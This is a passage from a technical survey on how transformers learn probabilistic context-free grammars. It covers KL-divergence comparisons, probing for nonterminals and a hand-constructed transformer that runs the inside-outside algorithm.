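|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.00008 | 0.00078 | 0.00450 | 0.00455 | 275 |
| Relative | 0.00011 | 0.00023 | 0.00034 | 0.00043 | 270 |
| Rotary | 0.00009 | 0.00023 | 0.00047 | 0.00060 | 272 |
| Position-only | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | 0.00058 | 0.00093 | 269 |
| Uniform | 0.00004 | 0.00036 | 0.00069 | 0.00112 | 269 |
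| True grammar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 268 |

On cfg3b, the easiest of these grammars, all five networks are close to perfect, and the uniform network has the lowest divergence. On cfg3f, the absolute version's divergence is ten times that of the relative version and four times that of a network whose attention weights never change. The absolute version's divergence of 0.00455 per token adds up to about 1.1 over a 250-token string, which guarantees only that at least a third of its output is valid. The relative version's 0.00043 per token guarantees about 90 percent.

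One possible reason is that the training windows are cut at random, so a constituent may begin at position 20 in one window and at position 400 in the next. A network with absolute positions has to learn that the same rules apply in both places. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even this network's attention weights come to depend mainly on distance, so it apparently learns a dependence on distance that is built into the other designs.

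The entropies show why diversity is a poor substitute for KL divergence. The uniform and position-only networks have entropies closest to the true value of 268 bits, but their probabilities are less accurate than those of the relative and rotary networks. The absolute network has the highest entropy and the least accurate probabilities.

The difference in accuracy also appears with a harder vocabulary. In what Allen-Zhu and Li call an implicit grammar, the sampler replaces each digit with a word drawn from that digit's bag of words. They applied this to cfg3i with 90 words and overlapping bags, so some words could stand for more than one digit. With all words in a bag equally likely and a 50-token prefix, the relative version completed 97.9 percent of strings correctly and the absolute version 70.4 percent.

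A network can get within 0.0011 of the true distribution of cfg3f without adjusting its attention to the string, so low divergence alone is not evidence that attention follows the parse tree. Fixed attention is still not as good as learned attention, and Allen-Zhu and Li expect it to do much worse on ordinary text. In the abstract of their 2025 journal version, they still rank absolute positions below relative and rotary ones, and call uniform attention "surprisingly effective".

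It also led to a new component, the Canon layer, which Allen-Zhu presents in *Architecture Design and the Magic of Canon Layers* (2025). A Canon layer adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it, with learned weights, so attention doesn't have to move information between neighboring tokens. Canon layers increase the size of GPT-2 small by less than half a percent. One of the study's five tasks is grammar learning. It uses cfg3f and two grammars with longer strings (200 to 1,000 tokens), cfg3j and cfg3k. Allen-Zhu again scores both validity and KL divergence.

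Without Canon layers, a transformer with rotary positions does best on the grammars, ahead of three architectures that replace full attention with a running summary of the text. Canon layers measurably improve its results, but they help more on a task that requires following chains of links, where they let it handle chains two to four times as long. Across the five tasks, they also bring a transformer with no position encoding up to about the level of the rotary one. All the networks had the same limited training, and Allen-Zhu cautions that the comparison measures how fast they learn, not what they could eventually learn.

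### What a small average can hide

Even KL divergence can hide a large error, because it is averaged over hundreds of tokens, most of which are easy to predict. In the grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, the root has four equally probable rules, including root → 20 20 and root → 20 21. A network could be perfect except that it uses the first of these in one string out of 400 instead of one out of four, and uses the second more often to make up the difference. It would almost never produce a quarter of the language, but every string it did produce would be valid. A sample of 20,000 would very likely contain no repeats, and the entropy would fall by only about half a bit if 20 and 21 generate equally varied substrings. The divergence would be about 1 per string. Strings with two symbols under the root have around 200 tokens, so this is about 0.005 per token, close to the figure for the absolute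 version on cfg3f.

Comparing frequencies directly would catch this fault. Allen-Zhu and Li did this by checking how often each symbol on each level occurs above each position in the string. The networks' frequencies agree closely with the grammar's, except that the absolute version deviates visibly on cfg3g and cfg3f.

Schulz and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the averaging explicit. They measure divergence over whole strings, without dividing by length. A next-token model's probability for a string is a product of one factor per token, so the log probability is a sum of per-token terms, which can be grouped by the subgrammar that generated each token. If S always rewrites as A followed by B, the divergence for S is the divergence on the A part plus the divergence on the B part, each averaged over the contexts in which that part occurs. The same split applies inside A and B, down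 to subgrammars that cannot be divided further.

The formula becomes simpler if the network treats a subgrammar identically wherever it occurs. Schulz and colleagues call such a network context-insensitive and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Under it, each subgrammar contributes its own divergence multiplied by the probability that the grammar uses it, so a subgrammar that occurs in one string out of a thousand can have a divergence of 5 and add only 0.005 to the total. Where S has a choice of rules, the total also includes the error in choosing between them, because a network could reproduce A and B perfectly and still use A too often.

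Recursion makes the sum refer to itself. Schulz and colleagues use this grammar:

```
S → x              probability p
S → ( S and S )    probability 1 − p
```

Let D be the divergence for everything that an S generates, and let C be the average error in choosing and writing out a single rule. An S contains on average 2(1 − p) further S's, and under the assumption of context-insensitivity each of them contributes another D. So

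```
D = C + 2(1 − p) × D

D = C / (2p − 1)
```

D is 1.25 times C when p is 0.9, 5 times C when p is 0.6, and 50 times C when p is 0.51. The ratio grows without limit as p approaches one half. Schulz and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on versions of this grammar with different values of p and found growth of the same general shape.

This growth comes from longer strings, not from individual tokens becoming harder to predict. The expected length of a string satisfies a similar equation, because each use of the second rule adds three tokens and two more S's. The solution is (3 − 2p) / (2p − 1). Dividing the divergence per string by this length gives a divergence per token of C / (3 − 2p), which stays between C/2 and C for all p above one half. A study that reports divergence per string and one that reports it per token can therefore give opposite impressions of the same network.

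The assumption of context-insensitivity can also hide rare errors, because a network may handle S well near the top of a tree and badly deep inside one. Another of Schulz and colleagues' grammars generates nested brackets, and after each opening bracket it opens another with probability 0.8 or writes an a with probability 0.2. Only about one group in 70,000 has 50 or more levels below its outermost bracket. Suppose a network is perfect until it reaches that depth, then gives every correct token a hundredth of its proper probability until the group closes. On such a group it would be wrong for about 60 tokens in a row, each adding 4.6 to the divergence. Averaged over all groups, whose mean length is 11 tokens, the divergence would be less than 0.0004 per token, which is lower than any of the five figures for cfg3f. In Schulz and colleagues' experiments, the transformer did reach a very low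 loss while its error grew with nesting depth.

### A grammar with an English vocabulary

All the grammars so far have small vocabularies. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) compared networks with the true distribution of a grammar closer in size to English. They extracted the grammar from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books, using a procedure that splits categories such as "noun phrase" into more specialized ones whenever this makes the sentences more probable. The grammar has 718 nonterminals, about 54,000 words and 2.5 million rules. They sampled 7.5 million sentences of 6 to 25 words (97 million tokens) from it and trained small transformers on them in a single pass.

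They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 100 means the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. For next-token prediction, the grammar's own probabilities give a perplexity of 183.1, and a GPT-2-type network reaches 192.8. For masked prediction, where the inside-outside algorithm gives the exact probabilities, the grammar gives 63.9 and the best network, a DeBERTa, reaches 71.1. The logarithm of the ratio of the network's perplexity to the grammar's estimates the KL divergence per token, which is 0.05 for the next-token model and 0.11 for the masked one.

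The GPT-2 model's perplexity is only 5 percent above the optimum, but its divergence is about a hundred times that of the relative version on cfg3f. This doesn't show that the English-like grammar is harder to parse, because the network also chooses among about 24,000 words instead of three digits, has one-seventh as many parameters and was trained on one-fiftieth as much data. The next-token comparison is also imprecise, because the exact calculation was so slow that Jumelet and Zuidema did it for only 1,100 tokens. The optimum is slightly off too, because it comes from the grammar without the limits on sentence length, which a network can learn from the training sentences.

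Jumelet and Zuidema broke down the masked model's errors by word class and found that its probabilities for punctuation and pronouns were close to the grammar's from early in training, while other classes took longer. They attribute the early result for punctuation to its dependence on position, since most sentences end in a period. A network can therefore lower its average loss considerably before it has learned much about the words whose probabilities depend on sentence structure.

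The same GPT-2 architecture reached a perplexity of 115.0 when trained on the original book sentences, much lower than the 192.8 on sentences generated from the grammar. Real sentences contain cues that the grammar does not preserve, which makes them easier to predict.

### Prefixes that the grammar cannot produce

KL divergence and the training loss are both averaged over strings drawn from the grammar, so neither depends on how a network continues a prefix that the grammar never generates. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li took valid 50-token prefixes and replaced each token, with a probability of 15 percent, with a randomly chosen digit. One replacement in three restores the original digit, so about five tokens in a prefix change. The network then had to produce a completion that would have been valid after the original prefix.

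Networks trained on clean data succeeded about 30 percent of the time. They can succeed because the rest of a string depends only on the higher-level symbols that the prefix has completed or left open. An altered digit therefore does no harm if the network still assigns the right symbol to the constituent containing it.

Allen-Zhu and Li then put errors in the training data in three ways. They replaced tokens at random with a probability of 15 percent, replaced symbols one level above the tokens with a probability of 10 percent, or changed those symbols according to a fixed substitution with a probability of 5 percent. Accuracy after damaged prefixes rose to about 79, 82 and 60 percent respectively. Altering every training string rather than only a tenth of them made little difference.

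These gains occur only at low sampling temperatures. At temperature 1 the network samples from its predictions unchanged, while at low temperatures such as 0.1 it nearly always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, networks trained on partly damaged data show what Allen-Zhu and Li call a mode switch. After a clean prefix they mostly produce valid completions, but after a damaged one they always make further mistakes. With no prefix, they produce faulty strings about as often as such strings occur in the training data.

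A network that had learned the mixed training data perfectly would behave this way. An error in the prefix shows that the string comes from the damaged part of the data, where the chance that none of the next 200 tokens is randomly replaced is less than one in a billion. A network that continued without mistakes would therefore fail to match the distribution. But each token in the damaged data is still far more likely to be intact than altered, so a network that always picks the most probable token tends to return to the grammar. Its accuracy at low temperature therefore reflects knowledge of the rules that is harder to see at temperature 1, where its samples reproduce the errors in the data. Allen-Zhu and Li note similar behavior in Llama and the davinci-003 version of GPT-3, which tend to continue ungrammatical prompts with more grammatical errors when the temperature is high.

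## What it means for hidden states to encode a nonterminal

A network that correctly completes a damaged string needs some record of the constituents in the string's prefix, but the network's output does not show how it stores them. Researchers look for that record with probes, which they train on labeled trees without changing the network's weights. In this literature, hidden states encode a nonterminal if a linear probe can predict it from them on new strings. A linear probe multiplies the numbers in a hidden state by learned weights, adds the products to get a score for each candidate symbol, and picks the highest-scoring symbol.

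The restriction to linear probes matters because the tokens alone determine almost every tree in cfg3f, the hardest of the digit grammars. A chart parser or a powerful enough neural probe could therefore recover nearly every nonterminal from the digits, whatever the network had learned. A linear probe cannot parse, so it can recover a nonterminal only if the hidden states already encode it in a nearly finished form. They might not, because different grammars can generate the same language, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, and nothing in the training strings favors the grammar the experimenter wrote.

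### Readable, computed and used

The fact that a probe can read a nonterminal from the hidden states doesn't show that the network computed the nonterminal or uses it to make predictions, though people often infer both. The probe may have computed the nonterminal itself from tokens that the network passed along.

Researchers test the claim about computation by comparing the probe's accuracy with a baseline, such as its accuracy on a network with random weights. Random layers still mix their inputs in ways that can help a probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8 to 2 percent by passing the images through untrained layers. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), transformers succeeded at many tasks when only their embeddings were trained. Researchers can therefore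 credit training only for accuracy above what the probe reaches on the untrained network.

Another option for comparison is layer zero, the token embeddings before any attention. These embeddings hold what the network learned in training about each word by itself, so comparing later layers with them isolates the contribution of context. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison in a twelve-layer masked network trained on text from their English-like grammar. They used a linear probe to predict how the depth of the tree changes from one pair of neighboring words to the next. Its accuracy was 60.6 percent at layer zero and 80.3 percent in the middle layers.

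A control task keeps the hidden states and replaces the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a version that gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For Zhao and colleagues' linear probe, selectivity rises from −0.152 at layer zero to 0.206 at layer nine. A probe with a hidden layer is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it also memorizes the random labels better, and its selectivity never exceeds 0.162.

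Selectivity has a flaw: it also increases when accuracy on the random labels falls. Between layer zero and layer nine, selectivity increases by 0.358, but the probe's accuracy on trees increases by only 0.195. The remaining 0.163 comes from a drop in accuracy on the random labels, probably because higher layers mix each word with its context, which makes the word harder to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar drop for a probe on a randomly initialized network. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing two probes on the same hidden states than for comparing layers or networks.

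A control that assigns each word a random label is of little use in a language of three digits, because any probe can memorize the labels. A better control for such languages preserves whatever a probe could learn from position. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of transformers and other networks trained on formal languages, trained its control probes on labels swapped between strings at the same position. Each position kept its usual mix of labels, but the labels no longer matched the string. For nested brackets, the control probes scored 24 percent, no better than guessing from position, while the real probes scored 100 percent.

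None of these controls tests whether the network uses the information. Suppose someone edits a trained network so that the layers after the probed one ignore the direction from which the probe decodes the nonterminal. The hidden states at the probed layer stay the same, and so does the probe's accuracy, but the nonterminal no longer affects any prediction. To detect the difference, an experimenter has to change the hidden states and observe the output. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also reports that, in models of English, probe accuracy fails to explain performance on tests of syntax.

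A grammar lets us predict what such a change should do. In the grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, the root can expand to 20 21, 20 19 21, 21 19 19 or 20 20. After a completed 21 at the start of a string, the next constituent must be a 19, while after a 20 it can be any of the three symbols. If an experimenter rewrote the network's record of an initial 20 as a 21, a network that used the record would then produce a 19. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment on BERT. Altering whether BERT's hidden states marked a word as part of a relative clause shifted its word predictions in the way English agreement requires.

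Erasing information is simpler than rewriting it, but the results are harder to interpret. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment that removes each hidden state's component along the probe's main direction and compares the effect with removing random directions. The altered states go only to the network's final output step, so the experiment can detect whether the network uses the information there, but not in earlier layers. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing one direction does not test necessity, because a network may hold the same information in several directions, and a newly trained probe could still find it.

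*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) requires three kinds of evidence before a hidden state counts as representing something. A probe must be able to read the information, the network must do worse when an intervention removes it, and the network must do better when an intervention corrects a wrong encoding. Probing alone supplies only the first kind, and even a successful erasure leaves the third untested.

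### A linear probe that reads every position

For each token and each level of the tree, Allen-Zhu and Li's probe is trained to predict the token's nonterminal ancestor, which is the symbol above it on that level, and whether the token is the last one in that symbol's subtree. They call such a subtree end an NT boundary. If an 8 on level six produces the tokens 3 3 1, for example, all three have the ancestor 8 on that level, and the 1 is a subtree end. If that 8 is also the last child of its parent, the same 1 is a subtree end on level five. The last token of the string is a subtree end on every level.

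For the ancestors of token i, the probe computes

```
G(i) = Σ  w(r, i, k) × f_r(E_k)                  over heads r and positions k

w(r, i, k) = exp(P(i,r) · P(k,r)) / Σ exp(P(i,r) · P(k′,r))     over positions k′
```

Here E_k is the hidden state at position k after the network's last layer. Each of the sixteen heads has a linear function f_r that turns a hidden state into one score per nonterminal. The head takes a weighted average of these scores over all positions in the window, where w is the weight on position k when the probe makes its prediction for token i. The weights come from vectors P, which the probe learns for each position. The final scores are the sum of the heads' averages. A second probe of the same form predicts the subtree ends.

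The formula resembles attention, but the weights w(r, i, k) depend only on the two positions, so after training they are the same for every string. For any given i, the probe is linear in the hidden states because it multiplies each one by a fixed matrix and adds up the results. If the weights also depended on content, the hidden states would determine both the weights and the values being averaged, making the probe an additional attention layer. It could then search the string for the end of a constituent and copy the label from there, and nobody could tell whether the network or the probe had done the parsing.

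An unrestricted linear function would be too large to train. The window has 512 positions with 768 numbers each, so each score would need 393,216 weights, and scoring 15 nonterminals at all 512 positions would take about 3 billion. The version with heads has fewer than 10 million weights and can still learn which symbols are common at each position.

### What the untrained network already gives away

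The following table shows the percentage of cfg3f tokens whose ancestor the probe predicts correctly. Each level has three symbols. The subtree lengths are rough averages that assume equal numbers of binary and ternary rules.

| Level | Tokens per subtree | Standard GPT | Relative attention | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (nearest the tokens) | 2.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 49.9 |
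| 4 | 16 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 39 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 59.1 |
| 2 (nearest the root) | 98 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

The untrained network does best at the two extremes, apparently for different reasons. Near the tokens, the probe can do well by combining the digits around position i, since two or three digits considerably narrow down the symbol directly above them. These digits remain recoverable even after random layers because each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received.

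A probe can often predict nonterminals near the root from a token's position alone. The four root rules above belong to cfg3f, the only one of the five hard grammars that allows four rules for a symbol. If all subtrees on level two had the same length and every string started at the beginning of the window, guessing 20 for each token in the first subtree would be right three times out of four. Guessing 19 in the second subtree and any third subtree would be right half the time, giving 60 percent accuracy over all tokens. If the probe could also distinguish long strings from short ones, and so roots with three children from roots with two, the same calculation would give 70 percent. This estimate is crude because the real subtrees vary in length, but position and string length are enough to explain the untrained network's 68.6 percent.

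Neither shortcut works well on level four. A subtree has about sixteen tokens, too many for the nearby digits to determine its symbol, and position doesn't help much because a string has about sixteen such subtrees. Training raises accuracy on this level by 50 points, the best evidence in the table that the networks compute nonterminals. The relative version makes 91 percent fewer errors than the untrained network on level four and 79 percent fewer on level two. The standard version makes 90 and 55 percent fewer, and its predictions are also much further from the grammar's probabilities. On cfg3h the untrained network already reaches 92.8 percent on level two, so the trained networks' perfect scores on that level are weak evidence that they compute nonterminals.

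High accuracy is also weak evidence of how a network arrives at the ancestors. On cfg3g, the version whose attention weights are fixed in advance scores 97.0 percent on level four and 98.9 on level two, compared with 96.7 and 99.0 for the relative version. A string's ancestors can therefore become linearly readable even when attention doesn't depend on the string.

Probe accuracy on subtree ends needs even more careful interpretation, because these ends are rare on the upper levels. Given the subtree lengths in the table, a probe that always predicted "no" would be correct about 60, 84, 94, 97 and 99 percent of the time, from level six to level two. The untrained network scores 91.7, 85.6, 94.8, 98.1 and 99.4 percent, so it hardly improves on this baseline on levels five to two. The relative version scores 100, 98.8, 99.0, 99.5 and 99.8 percent.

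The last of these figures is less impressive than it looks, because level two has so few subtree ends. A string of about 245 tokens has two or three, and the marker after the string reveals the final one. Missing all the others would give an error rate of 0.6 percent, which is the untrained network's error rate. The relative version's error rate of 0.2 percent amounts to one mistake in every two strings, and each string has only one or two ends that are hard to find.

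### Reading ancestors at subtree ends

A probe that reads every position can show that the hidden states jointly contain the tree, but not at which positions the information is stored. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore restricted the probe to position i alone, or to i and its two neighbors, by setting w to zero for every other k. When only position i remains, all sixteen heads read the same vector, so the probe is an ordinary linear classifier of a single hidden state. They tested the restricted probe only on tokens that end a subtree at the level being probed. In the left-to-right networks, the probe that includes the neighbors predicts the ancestor almost perfectly.

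This result assumes that the token is a subtree end, and a network that could not recognize subtree ends could not use the encoded information. A probe with the same restrictions shows that information about subtree ends is also largely available at the token or right next to it. Both kinds of probe also work on the unbalanced trees of cfg9.

The location follows from reading left to right, because the hidden state at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. After an initial 3, the network needs more tokens to tell an 8 (3 3 1) from a 9 (3 3). Nonterminals higher in the tree take more tokens to identify. At the first token of a string, no left-to-right network can identify the level-two ancestor correctly much more than three-quarters of the time, because three of the four root rules start with a 20 and the other starts with a 21. By the last token of that subtree, the hidden state can draw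 on about a hundred tokens.

Even then the evidence may be incomplete. If 3 3 is followed by a 2 or 3, the constituent was a 9, but a 1 could complete an 8. Reading the neighbor on the right therefore helps, though Allen-Zhu and Li remark that some subtree ends cannot be confirmed without reading further.

For a token early in a subtree, the full probe has to read the ancestor from the hidden states at later positions. The subtree's end position varies from string to string, but the probe uses the same weights w for all of them, so the probe may cause part of the shortfall on the upper levels of cfg3f. The same probe scores 100 percent on every level of cfg3b for all the trained left-to-right networks, and cfg3b strings vary less in length. The middle half have 251 to 308 tokens, compared with 191 to 302 in cfg3f. But cfg3b is also easier to learn, so the comparison doesn't show how much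 of the shortfall comes from the probe and how much from the network.

Parley used the same reasoning to choose where to probe a different grammar. In 27-token test strings generated with only ternary rules, he trained linear probes at tokens 9, 21 and 24, where the constituents he was interested in ended. The probes could recover the constituents' symbols there once the network had learned the relevant rules. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) shows that one vector can in principle hold such symbols, by constructing a transformer that assigns mutually perpendicular directions to the nonterminals. It leaves open how ordinary training leads to the more compressed arrangements of real networks.

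In these tests, Allen-Zhu and Li probed the output of the last layer. Attention in each layer reads the output of the layer before, so no other position reads the last layer's output. A nonterminal encoded there can therefore influence only the prediction of the next token. If later positions use the nonterminal to build larger constituents, the network must also encode it in an earlier layer.

### A masked model on the same strings

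Allen-Zhu and Li also trained DeBERTa, a masked language model, at the same size as their other networks. On cfg3f, the full probe correctly predicts only 77.5 percent of level-two ancestors from DeBERTa's hidden states, compared with 93.5 percent for the relative-attention GPT and 68.6 percent for the untrained network. The restricted probe fails to recover upper-level ancestors from DeBERTa's states at subtree ends.

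The restricted probe is an unfair comparison because a masked model reads the whole string at every position, so the last token of a constituent has no advantage over the first. That doesn't explain the result of the full probe, which covers all positions. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a masked model may need only the rules that govern a token's nearest neighbors, perhaps twenty tokens, because the visible tokens on both sides usually determine the hidden one. An experiment with artificial scenes in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) supports this idea. Masked transformers formed representations of composite objects only when the visible parts of the smaller objects inside them were not enough to fill in what was masked.

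DeBERTa's results on the easier grammars are hard to reconcile with the idea that masked training requires only twenty neighbors, because the upper levels should then be missing there too. On cfg3b, the probe correctly predicts at least 99.7 percent of ancestors from DeBERTa's hidden states at every level, and on cfg3h it is more accurate at level four for DeBERTa than for the relative version (99.8 against 97.8 percent). The shortfall appears only on the two hardest grammars, where accuracy at level two is 90.5 percent on cfg3g and 77.5 percent on cfg3f.

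At least two other causes would fit that pattern. First, the standard masking procedure, which Allen-Zhu and Li followed, blanks out 12 percent of tokens and replaces another 1.5 percent at random. In a grammar with more rules per symbol, each missing token leaves more parses possible, so the upper levels become harder to infer during training. Second, the network gets less training signal, because it predicts 15 percent of the tokens in a window, about 77 out of 512, while a next-token model predicts nearly all of them. Training for longer, or hiding long stretches instead of scattered tokens, would help to separate these explanations.

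The masked-prediction objective does not itself prevent a model from encoding upper-level symbols. Zhao and colleagues proved that the inside-outside algorithm gives the optimal masked prediction, which draws on the entire tree. In *How transformers learn structured data*, Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2024) trained masked transformers on trees of a fixed shape. They found that the models' predictions approached those of the exact algorithm, and they could read ancestors on different levels from the intermediate layers. Because the shape was fixed, though, these networks didn't have to find the constituents. Still, in the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Allen-Zhu and Li describe models like BERT and DeBERTa as struggling with deep structure in general, a broad conclusion to draw from two grammars and one training run on each.

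### Words that stand for terminals

The implicit grammars replace each digit with a word from that digit's bag, so the network has to learn from context which words are interchangeable. Allen-Zhu and Li made eight implicit versions of cfg3i, with 90 or 300 words, separate or overlapping bags, and equal or unequal word frequencies.

Their conclusion that bags of words add no difficulty holds for separate bags, where the standard, relative and rotary networks all produce valid strings at least 98 percent of the time. It doesn't hold for 90 words in overlapping bags, where the standard network fell far behind the relative one. With 300 words in overlapping bags, all five designs score practically 100 percent. One possible reason is that a word belonging to several bags is valid in more places, which makes the test more lenient.

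To find out where the network stores the hidden digit, Allen-Zhu and Li compared the embeddings of all 300 words and found that words from the same bag have similar embeddings. The comparison uses no probe, so a classifier's capacity cannot explain the result. The embeddings start out random, so the grouping must come from training. A layer-zero baseline would contain grammatical information here, because the embeddings already contain each word's category.

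It is easier to tell whether the model uses the information in these embeddings than whether it uses encoded nonterminals. A word enters the network only through its embedding, so every later layer would treat two words with the same embedding identically. But a word in two bags has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the embedding can record only that the word belongs to both. The later layers have to determine from the surrounding words which digit it replaced.

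## Building a transformer that runs the inside-outside algorithm

A probe shows what one trained network contains, but not what transformers in general can compute. To study the second question, theorists construct a network by choosing every weight by hand, then prove that it gives the right answer on every input. This proves that weights that work exist, but not that training would find any. The size of the constructed network is only an upper limit on the size needed, because a smaller network might also work.

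Zhao and colleagues constructed masked networks that run the inside-outside algorithm exactly, because they doubted whether a network of BERT's size could parse. Translating a parsing algorithm directly into a transformer takes more attention heads when the grammar has more nonterminals, and BERT has only twelve per layer. If no network of that size could parse even approximately, the trees that probes recover from BERT would have to come from a weaker computation that merely correlates with parsing.

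### Fitting the chart into the hidden states

A transformer has only one vector per token, so each vector has to store many chart entries. In the first version of Zhao and colleagues' construction, the vector at position i holds the inside and outside probabilities, for every nonterminal, of every span that starts at i and every span that ends at i. This takes 4Nn numbers for N nonterminals and sentences of at most n tokens. Another n numbers encode the position, with a 1 in the i-th place and zeros elsewhere. Before the first layer, the vectors contain probabilities only for single tokens, which the embeddings take directly from the rules that produce words.

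The double filing suits the inside recursion. A constituent covering tokens i to j has a left part that starts at i and a right part that ends at j. Wherever the cut falls, position i already holds the inside probability of the left part and position j that of the right part. An attention head for nonterminal A can therefore compute the whole sum from these two vectors:

```
weight(i, j) = ReLU [ Σ q(A → B C) × α(B, i, k) × α(C, k+1, j)  −  penalty ]
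```

The sum runs over B, C and every cut k. An attention head ordinarily computes a weight by multiplying two vectors with a matrix between them. Here the matrix contains A's rule probabilities, arranged so that only parts whose lengths add up correctly are multiplied together. In layer ℓ, the penalty is zero if j is exactly ℓ positions to the right of i and very large otherwise. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, then removes every weight except the one for that j.

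The remaining weight is the inside probability of A over tokens i to i+ℓ, and the head writes it into the vector at position i. The construction depends on replacing the standard softmax with ReLU. Softmax rescales a head's weights to add up to one, so a head attending to a single position would always give it a weight of 1, and the probability would be lost.

Layer 1 computes inside probabilities for spans of two tokens, layer 2 for spans of three, and layer n−1 for the whole string. In layer ℓ, a second set of heads attends ℓ positions to the left and stores the same probabilities at each span's last token.

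Layer n prepares the outside pass by setting the outside probability of the start symbol over the whole string to 1 and using two heads to copy inside probabilities to neighboring positions. The copying is necessary because the outside recursion uses the inside probability of a span's sibling, and the left sibling of a span starting at i ends at i−1, one position away from where the head needs it. The remaining n−1 layers compute outside probabilities, from the longest spans down to single tokens, again attending at one fixed distance per layer. The recursion has one sum for right children and one for left children, which takes two heads per nonterminal. Storing the results at both ends of the span doubles that to four. The whole network has 2n−1 layers with 4N heads each.

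### "aaa", layer by layer

For "aaa" and the grammar with the rules S → S S (0.3) and S → a (0.7), N is 1 and n is 3. The network needs five layers, four heads and vectors of 15 numbers.

| Layer | Distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | – | rule S → a | inside 0.7 for each token |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 | inside 0.147 for tokens 1–2 and 2–3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 × (0.7 × 0.147 + 0.147 × 0.7) | inside 0.06174 for tokens 1–3 |
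| 3 | 1 | copy inside values to neighbors | outside 1 for tokens 1–3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 | outside 0.21 for tokens 1–2 and 2–3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0441 + 0.0441 | outside 0.0882 for each token |

In layer 2, position 1 attends only to position 3. Position 1 holds 0.7 for the first token and 0.147 for the first two, and position 3 holds the same values for the last token and the last two. The head pairs the single token on each side with the two tokens on the other, so one attention weight covers both split points and both trees.

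In layer 4, position 1 attends to position 2 to compute the outside probability of the first two tokens. The calculation uses the outside probability of the whole string, which is 1 and is stored at position 1, and the 0.7 that layer 3 copied from position 3 to position 2. In layer 5, each position attends to itself. The middle token, for example, can be the right child of tokens 1–2 or the left child of tokens 2–3, and each case contributes 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.0441 to its outside probability.

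### A version with a quarter of the heads

Zhao and colleagues then halved the storage. In their second version, each position stores inside probabilities only for spans that end there and outside probabilities only for spans that start there. The two ends of a span no longer hold all the values a head needs, so the head attends to the possible cuts instead. To compute the inside probability of a span ending at i, it attends to every position j where the left part could end. Position j stores the left part's inside probability, and position i stores the right part's. Each attention weight is one cut's contribution, and the weights add up to the span's inside probability.

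In "aaa", position 3 now attends to positions 1 and 2 in layer 2 and gives each a weight of 0.03087, the probability of one of the two trees. At each position it attends to, the head selects the entry of the right length using a vector that depends only on the distance between the two positions. In the outside half of the network, the same method selects outside probabilities at positions to the left and inside probabilities at positions to the right, so one head can compute both sums. This version still has 2n−1 layers and needs N heads per layer and about 2Nn dimensions. Its inside half attends only to the left, so a left-to-right network such as GPT could also run that half.

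### The size for English

The Penn Treebank grammar that Zhao and colleagues used has 1,600 nonterminals, and the treebank's sentences average about 25 words. For a sentence of that length, the second version needs 2 × 1,600 × 25 = 80,000 dimensions, about 50 layers and 1,600 heads per layer. By comparison, BERT has 768 dimensions, 12 layers and 12 heads per layer.

The comparison makes the construction look better than it is, for two reasons. First, a network built for 25 words cannot process a sentence of 26, and raising the limit to 50 words would double both the dimensions and the layers. Second, each of its heads compares full vectors of 80,000 numbers, whereas a BERT head first reduces the vectors to 64 numbers.

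Most of the 1,600 nonterminals are rare, so Zhao and colleagues kept only the ones that most often label constituents in the treebank. They kept 20 that rewrite to pairs of nonterminals and 45 that rewrite to words. This reduces the number of attention heads from 1,600 to 20, because each head handles one nonterminal. Computing outside probabilities for the 45 word-level nonterminals would still require 45 heads in the last layer, so the construction spreads that computation over three layers, for a total of 2n+1 layers.

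The vectors also shrink. They still store inside probabilities for the 268 word-level nonterminals that the 20 nonterminals can produce (rounded up to 270 in the calculation), since these come from the embeddings and require no attention heads. They also need 20 numbers for each span length above one word in each half of the algorithm, and 45 for the word-level outside probabilities. The total for a sentence of n words is 275 + 40n, or 1,275 for 25 words.

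A low-rank projection removes five more heads. If some nonterminals tend to be probable together, a smaller set of weighted sums preserves most of the information in a span's 20 inside probabilities. One head can compute any such sum, because the heads for different nonterminals differ only in their matrices of rule probabilities, and those matrices can be added with the desired weights. So 15 heads compute 15 sums, and a linear layer reconstructs approximate values for all 20 nonterminals. To choose the weights, Zhao and colleagues took the top eigenvectors of a matrix that records how the nonterminals' span probabilities vary together in the treebank. They did this separately for each span length, which worked better than sharing one projection across lengths.

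The following table shows how each step affects sentence F1 and perplexity. Sentence F1 measures how well the predicted tree's spans match the treebank's, combining the share of predicted spans that are correct with the share of true spans that the parser finds. Perplexity is for predicting a single hidden word, measured on 200 sentences sampled from the grammar.

| Frequent nonterminals | Heads | Sentence F1 | Perplexity |
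|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1,600 | 78.8 | 50.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 75.4 | 54.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 71.9 | 55.2 |
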